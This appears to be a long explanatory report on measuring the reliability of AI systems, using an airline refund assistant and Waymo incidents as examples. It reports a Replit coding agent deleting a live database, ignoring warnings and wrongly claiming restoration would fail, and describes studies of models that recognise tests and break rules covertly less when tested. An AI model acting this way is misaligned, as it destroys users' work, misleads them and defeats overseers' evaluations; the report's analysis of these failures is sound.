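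Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in a different way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

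Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. After 74,364 units it was 1,054, so nearly 12 times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

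Computers can run tests faster than inputs arrive in real use, and Butler and Finelli accept that this shortens testing for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, one failure would be expected in 16 days of testing at their target rate. At one input an hour, it would take 32 years. Faster testing saves no time for a flight-control computer, because it already handles ten or more inputs a second.

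The refund assistant does well by this standard. If a test takes 30 seconds and the airline runs 1,000 copies at once, it can finish 300,000 tests in two and a half hours. But clerks have to decide whether each answer was right, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes a case. Adelard sees the same bottleneck in most applications of AI, where a person must either label each test case beforehand or review the output.

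According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What can break the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that testers sample independent tests from the same distribution as real use, that the system stays the same, and that the grader recognises every failure.

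Real use is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that using a system "randomly" does not sample its operational profile, the mix of demands it will actually meet. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that a general AI agent even has such a profile, since it may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. A preset scenario partly answers this objection. The refund assistant serves signed-in passengers and uses three named tools, so the airline can draw test requests at random from last month's log. But that log won't include requests prompted by the new timetable or the next strike.

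Many machine-learning teams instead split one dataset into training and test sets. Adelard warns that this shows how well the model fits the data but not how it will behave in use. If the dataset lacks evening flights from western airports, the test set will lack them too.

Test cases that are near copies of each other are not independent. Suppose a tester takes 30 real requests and writes each in ten different ways. If the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, each set of ten carries about as much information as 1.8 independent tests. The 300 clean results are then equivalent to roughly 55 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

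The system may also change during the test or soon after it. At 10,000 requests a month, the airline would need 30 months of live traffic to collect 300,000 cases, and its vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then. Adelard advises revalidating the system completely after any change to the training process, because even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. The assistant's behavior may also change without an update if it keeps notes on past customers.

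A grader that misses failures makes the bound too low. If it detects only 80% of them, 600 clean results support a bound of 0.63% instead of 0.5%. If it counts days by UTC, as the faulty assistant did, it will detect none of the date failures, however large the test is.

### Ten finds in a thousand trials

An adversarial search breaks the first assumption by design. If a tester finds ten failures in 1,000 trials, the failure rate in use could be far below 1%, because the tester was looking for failures. It could also be above 1% if the tester looked in the wrong places.

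A tester who knows how the search chose its inputs can correct for that choice. Let q(x) be the probability that the search tries input x, and p(x) the probability of that input in real use. The importance-weighted estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it didn't. An input that the search tried 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth of a failure.

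Suppose the payment system's confirmation goes missing on one real request in 1,000. The tester removes it in half of 1,000 trials, chosen at random, and otherwise draws requests from the log. The assistant pays twice in ten of the trials without a confirmation and makes no mistakes in the rest. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated rate is

10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

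or one request in 50,000.

The airline can say that missing confirmations cause double payments on about one request in 50,000, but the assistant's overall failure rate could be much higher. The 500 trials with a normal confirmation produced no failures, but by the rule of three, the failure rate on ordinary requests could still be as high as 0.6%. A single failure in those trials would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate a hundredfold.

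The method also misses failures that the search could never reach, since q is zero for them. In other cases q is often unknown, because nobody can calculate how likely a human tester was to type a particular message, and an adaptive search changes its probabilities with every trial. When q is unknown, the airline can work out what triggers the failure and count how often that trigger occurs in its log. The count would show that the date fault affects one request in 200, regardless of how many times a tester had set it off.

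### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Language models choose words by probability, so a tester who can read those probabilities can measure the risk of a wrong answer that never appeared. Suppose the assistant must write either "refund" or "refuse", and the tester reads the probability of the wrong word on 1,000 requests. The probability is one in a million on 990 requests and one in 1,000 on the other ten, for an average of about one in 91,000. Running each request once would almost certainly have produced no failures, and the rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 0.3%, far above the measured average.

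A tester can try to forecast still rarer failures from the worst cases in the sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. If that trend continues, the riskiest of 100,000 would have a one in ten chance. This extrapolation works only if the more dangerous requests resemble the ones already seen. A fault with a sharp trigger gives no such warning, because the wrong word may remain almost impossible until the trigger occurs. The calculation is also much harder if the assistant reasons at length before it decides, since many chains of reasoning can end in the same mistake.

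### Trends in 479 disengagements

Operating data avoid the problem of imitating real use, but they bring difficulties of their own. Pan and colleagues also used the Californian disengagement records, which contain 479 events from four companies, to see whether each company had improved over the two years. Their model takes the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

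where α sets a company's starting rate and β its trend. A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile as time passes.

For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, with a standard error of 0.011. The estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But that standard error is valid only if disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times the mean, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The estimate is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

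| Company | Disengagements | Variance relative to Poisson | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Over a year, the change in Waymo's rate per mile could be anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of 13%. The data are therefore not evidence that Waymo had stopped improving, and its rate was already the lowest of the four. Pan and colleagues conclude only that one should keep monitoring and not report progress. Cruise and Pony AI did improve by this measure, even with the larger errors.

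The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain the extra variation. Bad months may have come in clusters, or the companies may have changed their routes or their mix of vehicles. The refund assistant's log would have the same problem. If a strike caused 30 failures in a week, the airline would learn much less from them about an ordinary month than from 30 failures spread over the year.

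### The assurance case

Engineers have justified confidence in airliner software, even though nobody has tested it for a billion hours. The confidence that testing can't provide comes from knowledge of the design. Engineers set out this knowledge in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a main claim about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy in which each claim rests on narrower ones, and the lowest claims rest on observations, measurements or experiments. The engineers must show that the requirements make the system safe in its environment, that the specification meets the requirements, and that the finished system meets the specification. They must also show that anything else in the software, such as the unused parts of a library, does no harm.

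Knowledge of a system's design changes how much reliability engineers can infer from a test. Suppose they are 95% confident that the system contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, under a method called conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers can then expect about another 10n hours without a failure. Even if the remaining 5% of belief falls on the failure rate that most reduces the system's chance of surviving those 10n hours, that chance is about 96%. An observer who started in complete ignorance would put it at 9%.

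Nearly all of that 96% comes from the initial 95%, so the argument is only as good as the engineers' reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of such confidence, noting that software engineers had often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. If a vendor's method has met its target on all n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes. They accepted that a good record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

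Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a trained model can supply this kind of prior confidence, so they would make the case for the guards around it. For the airline, the argument might run like this:

- **Main claim:** the assistant sends money to a stranger on fewer than one request in 100,000.
- **Claim about the model:** it proposes such a payment on fewer than one request in 1,000. Evidence: 3,000 clean tests drawn from the log.
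- **Claim about the guard:** the program that compares the payee with the booking misses fewer than one such payment in 100. Evidence: 300 wrong payments, all blocked, and a review of its code.

Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000, and this takes 3,300 tests instead of 300,000. With 95% confidence in each claim, the airline can have at least 90% confidence that both are true.

This saving depends on the 300 wrong payments resembling those the model would really propose. The model proposed no wrong payments in its 3,000 tests, so the airline had to invent them or take them from an adversarial search. If the model's real mistakes come from a corrupted booking record, and the guard reads the same record, the guard may miss every one. The code review therefore has to establish where the guard gets its data, because testing more invented payments would not reveal it.

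The airline can also limit how much it needs to prove at first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "bootstrapping", in which a system that will eventually run for a billion hours initially needs evidence for only its first year, perhaps 100,000 hours. With strong prior confidence, that takes 10,000 hours of testing, and each year without failure then provides evidence for the next. Early users bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. Without justified prior confidence, a year without failure supports only an even chance of another.

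### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require evidence of this kind for some systems. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

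On robustness, the article requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use redundancy to achieve this, including backup and fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. Providers whose systems keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Where appropriate, they must also guard against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail.

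These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 15 specifies neither a failure rate nor a number of tests. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the technical standards, and a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Until then, what counts as "appropriate" is largely a matter of judgement. The refund assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, so the airline would have to set its own standard of evidence.

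### What to ask to see

Someone who has to judge the airline's claim should ask for records that a summary can hide:

- **Every round of testing, including the abandoned ones.** An assistant that fails on 1% of requests passes 300 tests in a row only 5% of the time. If the vendor tries ten times with fresh requests, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean round to report.
- **The method of choosing test requests.** The judge should compare the mix of tickets, languages and departure times with the latest month of real use, and count variants of one request together.
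- **The exact versions tested.** The model, instructions, fare rules and tools should match those now in service, or someone should have recorded and retested the differences.
- **The grader's own test results.** These should include failures that someone planted, among them a few that the assistant once made itself.
- **The search's finds, separately from the failure rate.** For each one, the airline should give the cause, the repair and the number of times the trigger occurred in its log.
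- **Monthly failures next to monthly requests.** A yearly total conceals both clusters and changes in traffic.
- **The events that would end the claim.** The airline might suspend it after one payment to a stranger, a change of model, or a month in which tickets involving several airlines exceed the share it tested.

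## What happens outside the preset scenario

Tests drawn from a preset scenario measure how a system behaves in that scenario and nowhere else. Suppose a share u of the airline's real requests falls outside it. The failure rate in use is then

failure rate = (1 − u) × r_in + u × r_out

where r_in is the failure rate inside the scenario and r_out the rate outside it. With 600 clean tests the airline can put r_in below 0.5%, but it has learned nothing about r_out. If 2% of requests fall outside the scenario and the assistant gets half of them wrong, they add a whole percentage point to the failure rate, twice what the airline allows in total. Further tests inside the scenario can't lower that part.

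Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the inputs in a system's training or tests and those it meets in use.

### How the evidence weakens

Some inputs are missing from the specification. A passenger might paste in a letter from a travel insurer and ask the assistant to follow its instructions. No test contained such a letter, but the assistant will still produce a decision.

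More often, a request combines familiar complications in a new way. Suppose eight complications, such as a name change or a missed connection, each affect 5% of requests, independently of one another. About 0.6% of requests, or 58 a month, then have three or more. There are 56 ways to choose three complications from eight, so the airline sees each combination about once a month. A test of 600 requests will include only three or four with three or more complications. Real complications also tend to occur together, since one storm can cause missed connections, rebookings and lost bags.

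Gradual drift is harder to see. The assistant gets 99% of simple tickets right, but only 79% of tickets involving several airlines. If the share of these harder tickets grows from 10% by one percentage point a month, the error rate rises from 3% to 5.4% in a year. At first, each month adds only about 20 errors to 300, hardly more than the ordinary variation of about 17. The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. If the airline shortens its refund deadline and nobody updates the fare-rule store, some of the old answers become wrong even though the requests look familiar.

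A change to a tool can undo a repair. Suppose engineers fixed the date fault by converting UTC to local time, and the database's supplier later starts sending local times. The code then converts times that are already local. A flight that leaves Los Angeles at two in the morning on 15 June appears to leave at seven in the evening on 14 June, and the assistant refuses a customer who cancelled in time, on 8 June. The effect of a new model is harder to predict. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by members of the team that measured agents' consistency, warns that newer models are not always more reliable and recommends retesting them at regular intervals.

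People also adapt to the system. Once someone posts online the wording that gets the assistant to accept a false claim of a manager's approval, 50 such claims a month may become 500. When customers can profit from a trigger, last month's log is a poor guide to how often it will occur. They can also keep adapting, as the attackers of language-model defences did.

Finally, redundant parts face the same new situation, so they can fail together. Suppose an airline's refund assistant and its checker together let through one wrong payment in 100,000 requests. The airline then introduces a fare that it refunds only in vouchers, and both programs treat it as an ordinary refundable ticket. If one request in 1,000 involves the new fare, wrong payments become about 100 times as common, even if the two programs' errors were almost independent in every earlier test.

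### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when no part has broken. ISO (2022) defines its aim, "safety of the intended functionality", as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in the specification or in the system's performance. According to Ansys, a maker of engineering software, the standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. ISO's 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, calls the two hazardous categories areas 2 and 3.

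| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Engineers can shrink Area 2 by repairing the system and repeating the known scenarios until it handles them. They shrink Area 3 by discovering hazards, which then move into Area 2, where engineers can work on them. They can't list what remains in Area 3, so the standard's goal there, as ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes it, is a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios.

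A formula that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's gives a rough estimate of how much remains unseen:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / cases seen

If clerks sort a month's log of 10,000 requests by type of situation and 40 types appear only once, about 0.4% of the next month's requests will be of a type missing from the log. The estimate includes harmless new types as well as hazardous ones, and it depends on how finely the clerks sort. It also assumes that next month's requests resemble this month's.

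That assumption fails when a company expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, spreads to more American cities (15 so far), its cars keep encountering situations they have no preset response for. Each new city can add scenarios to Area 3 faster than testing in the old ones removes them.

### The San Francisco power cut

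A situation known to be safe for one car may pose an unknown hazard for a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark lights. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops but may ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits until a remote worker answers its request. The company had introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

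This time, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The timeline combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks the road |
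| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | Staff report that a stopped Waymo car is blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

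An invented example shows how such a check can fail. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average eight cars need help at once, and more than 20 do so less than one moment in 10,000, so 20 remote workers seem ample. If a power cut raises each car's need to 10%, 80 cars need help at once and 60 have to wait. This can happen even if the workers and cars all perform exactly as they did in tests, because the cars no longer need help independently. The assumption of independence also fails when redundant programs share a fault.

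Waiting cars also create more work. Stanford CIS notes that some of the taxis blocked one another, so a worker might have to free one car before another could move. That is hard if the help system treats every car as a separate case.

The power cut weakened the backups too. It knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports from Waymo's testimony that the hotline for emergency crews slowed down under the same surge of requests. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. They had already had this problem on one day in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes produced no effective response.

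During the outage, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully. Dividing the stops by the crossings doesn't give a failure rate for dark junctions, because the stops include some that ordinary traffic caused, and one car could stop several times.

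Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At a hearing in March, its director of product management said that cars notified of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the bottleneck, but also a human check when the streets are most disorderly. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without that check, because Waymo's figure doesn't separate out the crossings that a person had confirmed.

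The repair also addresses only one trigger. On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic around a fireworks display immobilised dozens of Waymo cars, which blocked key streets and trapped city shuttles, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Classifying the December failure as "many cars stop at once" is more useful than classifying it as "dark traffic lights", because the broader class covers both events. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

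### Two other failures in use

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports that the app's test and live versions shared one database, which the agent could change directly. The agent ran destructive commands after some queries came back empty. It had also kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it.

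The shared database and the agent's access to it are well documented. The reason the model chose those commands is not well documented, and its own explanation afterwards is weak evidence. Replit didn't need to know the reason to separate the two databases and improve the restoration system. It now says its agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

In the other case, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Within days, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026)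 reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it filed its recall on 19 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Regulators are also examining why most of the cars' violations involving stopped school buses came after a software update meant to prevent them.

A second recall on the same day has a clearer cause. A car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car was then involved in a collision. The car would have passed a test with a visible officer, and it might also have passed one with an obstructed view and no officer.

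### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Incident counts, like disengagements, don't give a failure rate unless the exposure is also known. Eight cars in closed lanes might represent eight mistakes in 100 encounters with closed lanes or in 100,000. Within days of reading about Replit, Vanlightly came across a second coding agent failure, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. The two reports show that such failures happen and that people share them, but without the number of sessions they don't give a rate either. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives only to classify causes, and want public registers to record how many systems are in use and for how many hours or tool calls.

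The number of incidents is uncertain too. San Francisco found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It removed duplicates but believes it missed many cases because staff put emergency work before paperwork. An entry in an incident register may be even less direct evidence of what happened. For instance, an AI system wrote the summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Malfunction During San Francisco July 4th* (2026).

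### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could avoid many of these failures if it recognised that an input was unfamiliar and stopped. Its confidence is a poor signal for this. Suppose a simple program has learned from past requests to estimate the chance that a customer is owed a refund as

1 / (1 + e^(7 − d))

where d is the number of days between cancellation and departure. The estimate is 73% at eight days and 99.3% at twelve. In every training example, d was below 60. The airline now starts selling non-refundable tickets a year ahead, and a customer cancels one 300 days before departure. The program is practically certain that a refund is due, because the formula keeps rising where there were no examples to correct it. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network can likewise become almost completely confident far from its training data.

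Dedicated detectors compare an input, or the model's internal response to it, with what is normal for the training data. Researchers score a detector by the probability that it rates an unfamiliar input as more unusual than a familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. On OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark that includes ImageNet photographs, strong detectors score around 0.95 on images very unlike the training classes but only about 0.8 on images similar to them. The similar images matter more in a preset scenario, where a new fare looks much like an old one. The Princeton team's tests of discrimination showed that an agent's stated confidence is no substitute for a detector.

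Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of the airline's 10,000 monthly requests are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the familiar ones. It flags 80 unfamiliar requests and 990 familiar ones, so fewer than one in 13 flagged requests is unfamiliar. The total of 1,070 also exceeds the airline's limit on referrals. This kind of detector also misses any change in the airline's refund deadline, because the requests look the same as before.

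### Models that recognise tests

A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

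There is some evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning lowered the rate. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when the model is used outside tests.

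Suppose a model breaks a rule on 0.1% of requests that it takes for tests and on 2% of those it takes for real, and that it judges correctly 90% of the time. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

while the rate in real use is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 1.81%

or about six times as high. A larger test would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

If the refund assistant suspects a test, that could affect whether it follows a rule it is able to break, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening a booking. The date fault is a counting mistake, so suspecting a test makes no difference to it. The airline can reduce the gap between test and live behavior by replaying real requests with realistic tool results, and by grading a sample of live cases, which the model has no reason to treat differently.

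### Whether broader training solves the problem

Developers might answer that training models on broader data will leave fewer situations that differ from what they were trained on. The clearest evidence comes from image classification. In 2021 OpenAI compared its CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, with a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. Each classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP classified 60.2% correctly and the other network 25.2%. Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the variety of CLIP's training images was the main reason for such gains.

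Language models have made some of the same progress. GPT-5.5 handled reworded airline tasks better than GPT-5.2 did, but reliability has improved less on GAIA's open-ended questions.

These results don't show whether a broadly trained model handles new cases better or whether fewer cases are new to it. CLIP, for example, had probably been trained on many sketches. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer whose unusual cases are common somewhere on the internet, but it is very important for cases unlikely to be in the training data, such as a new fare, a private database or a street layout that exists for one evening.

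Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver before the power failed, and the company says they cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls the cars very adept in normal conditions, but describes one that tried to pass a police car weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic. A human driver who had never seen the manoeuvre would probably have stayed behind. A system can be safer than people on average and still fail in situations that an ordinary person would handle, and the average alone can't show how many such situations remain.

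People are also tempted to widen the scenario when a model has broader abilities. If a better model halves r_out but the airline then lets it handle three times as many unlisted requests, failures outside the scenario rise by 50%.

### Responses and their costs

The most direct response is to narrow the scenario. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company stopped using freeways throughout the country. This prevents freeway failures but makes trips slower and loses business. Under new California rules, the state can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, according to the trucking site CDLLife. The airline could similarly send every new fare to staff until it has tested the assistant on it, but this works only if software can recognise a new fare.

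Restricted permissions limit the damage from inputs that nobody recognises. If Replit's agent has only read-only access to a copy of the live database, it can't delete live data, however badly it misjudges a task. The copy may lag slightly, though, and a person has to make legitimate changes.

Expanding deployment in stages exposes fewer people to the first mistakes. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the state requires 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles, along with a structured safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a certain failure puts its rate below about one in 17,000 miles. That is useful for stalls and wrong turns, but 50,000 miles is far too few to assess the risk of deaths. A small fleet also can't reveal failures that occur only in large ones. For example,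 20 cars in a power cut would not have overwhelmed Waymo's staff.

Companies therefore have to rehearse for the surge. San Francisco wants joint exercises with the operators. California now requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. To meet that limit in a crisis, a company must pay for staff who are idle on most days. If a strike brought the airline 5,000 requests in a day and half went to clerks, handling those at five minutes each would take about 208 hours of staff time.

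Monitoring can catch slower changes if the sample is large enough. If the assistant's true failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of failures in a monthly sample of 300 graded requests rises only from 1.5 to 3, while in a sample of 2,000 it rises from 10 to 20. With the larger sample, an alarm set at 17 failures would catch the change in about 78% of months and would go off by mistake in about 3% of months when the rate hasn't changed, but grading takes 167 hours a month. Tracking the mix of fares, airports and languages takes much less work, and the airline can use any shift to decide which requests the clerks should grade.

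Each change of model or tool also requires new tests. Repeating the airline's test of 600 to 1,260 requests takes 50 to 105 hours of grading, so if the vendor updates its model every two weeks, the airline may not finish retesting one version before the next arrives. The airline could ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available, but it would then wait longer for improvements.

When none of this prevents a failure, it helps if someone can reverse the action. The Princeton researchers consider this especially important when no person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. The airline could hold each refund for a day, which would give its monitoring time to find a double payment but make every customer wait. Engineers should also practice the reversal and keep it out of the agent's control. Lemkin recovered the database only because he tried a restoration that the agent had said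 would fail.
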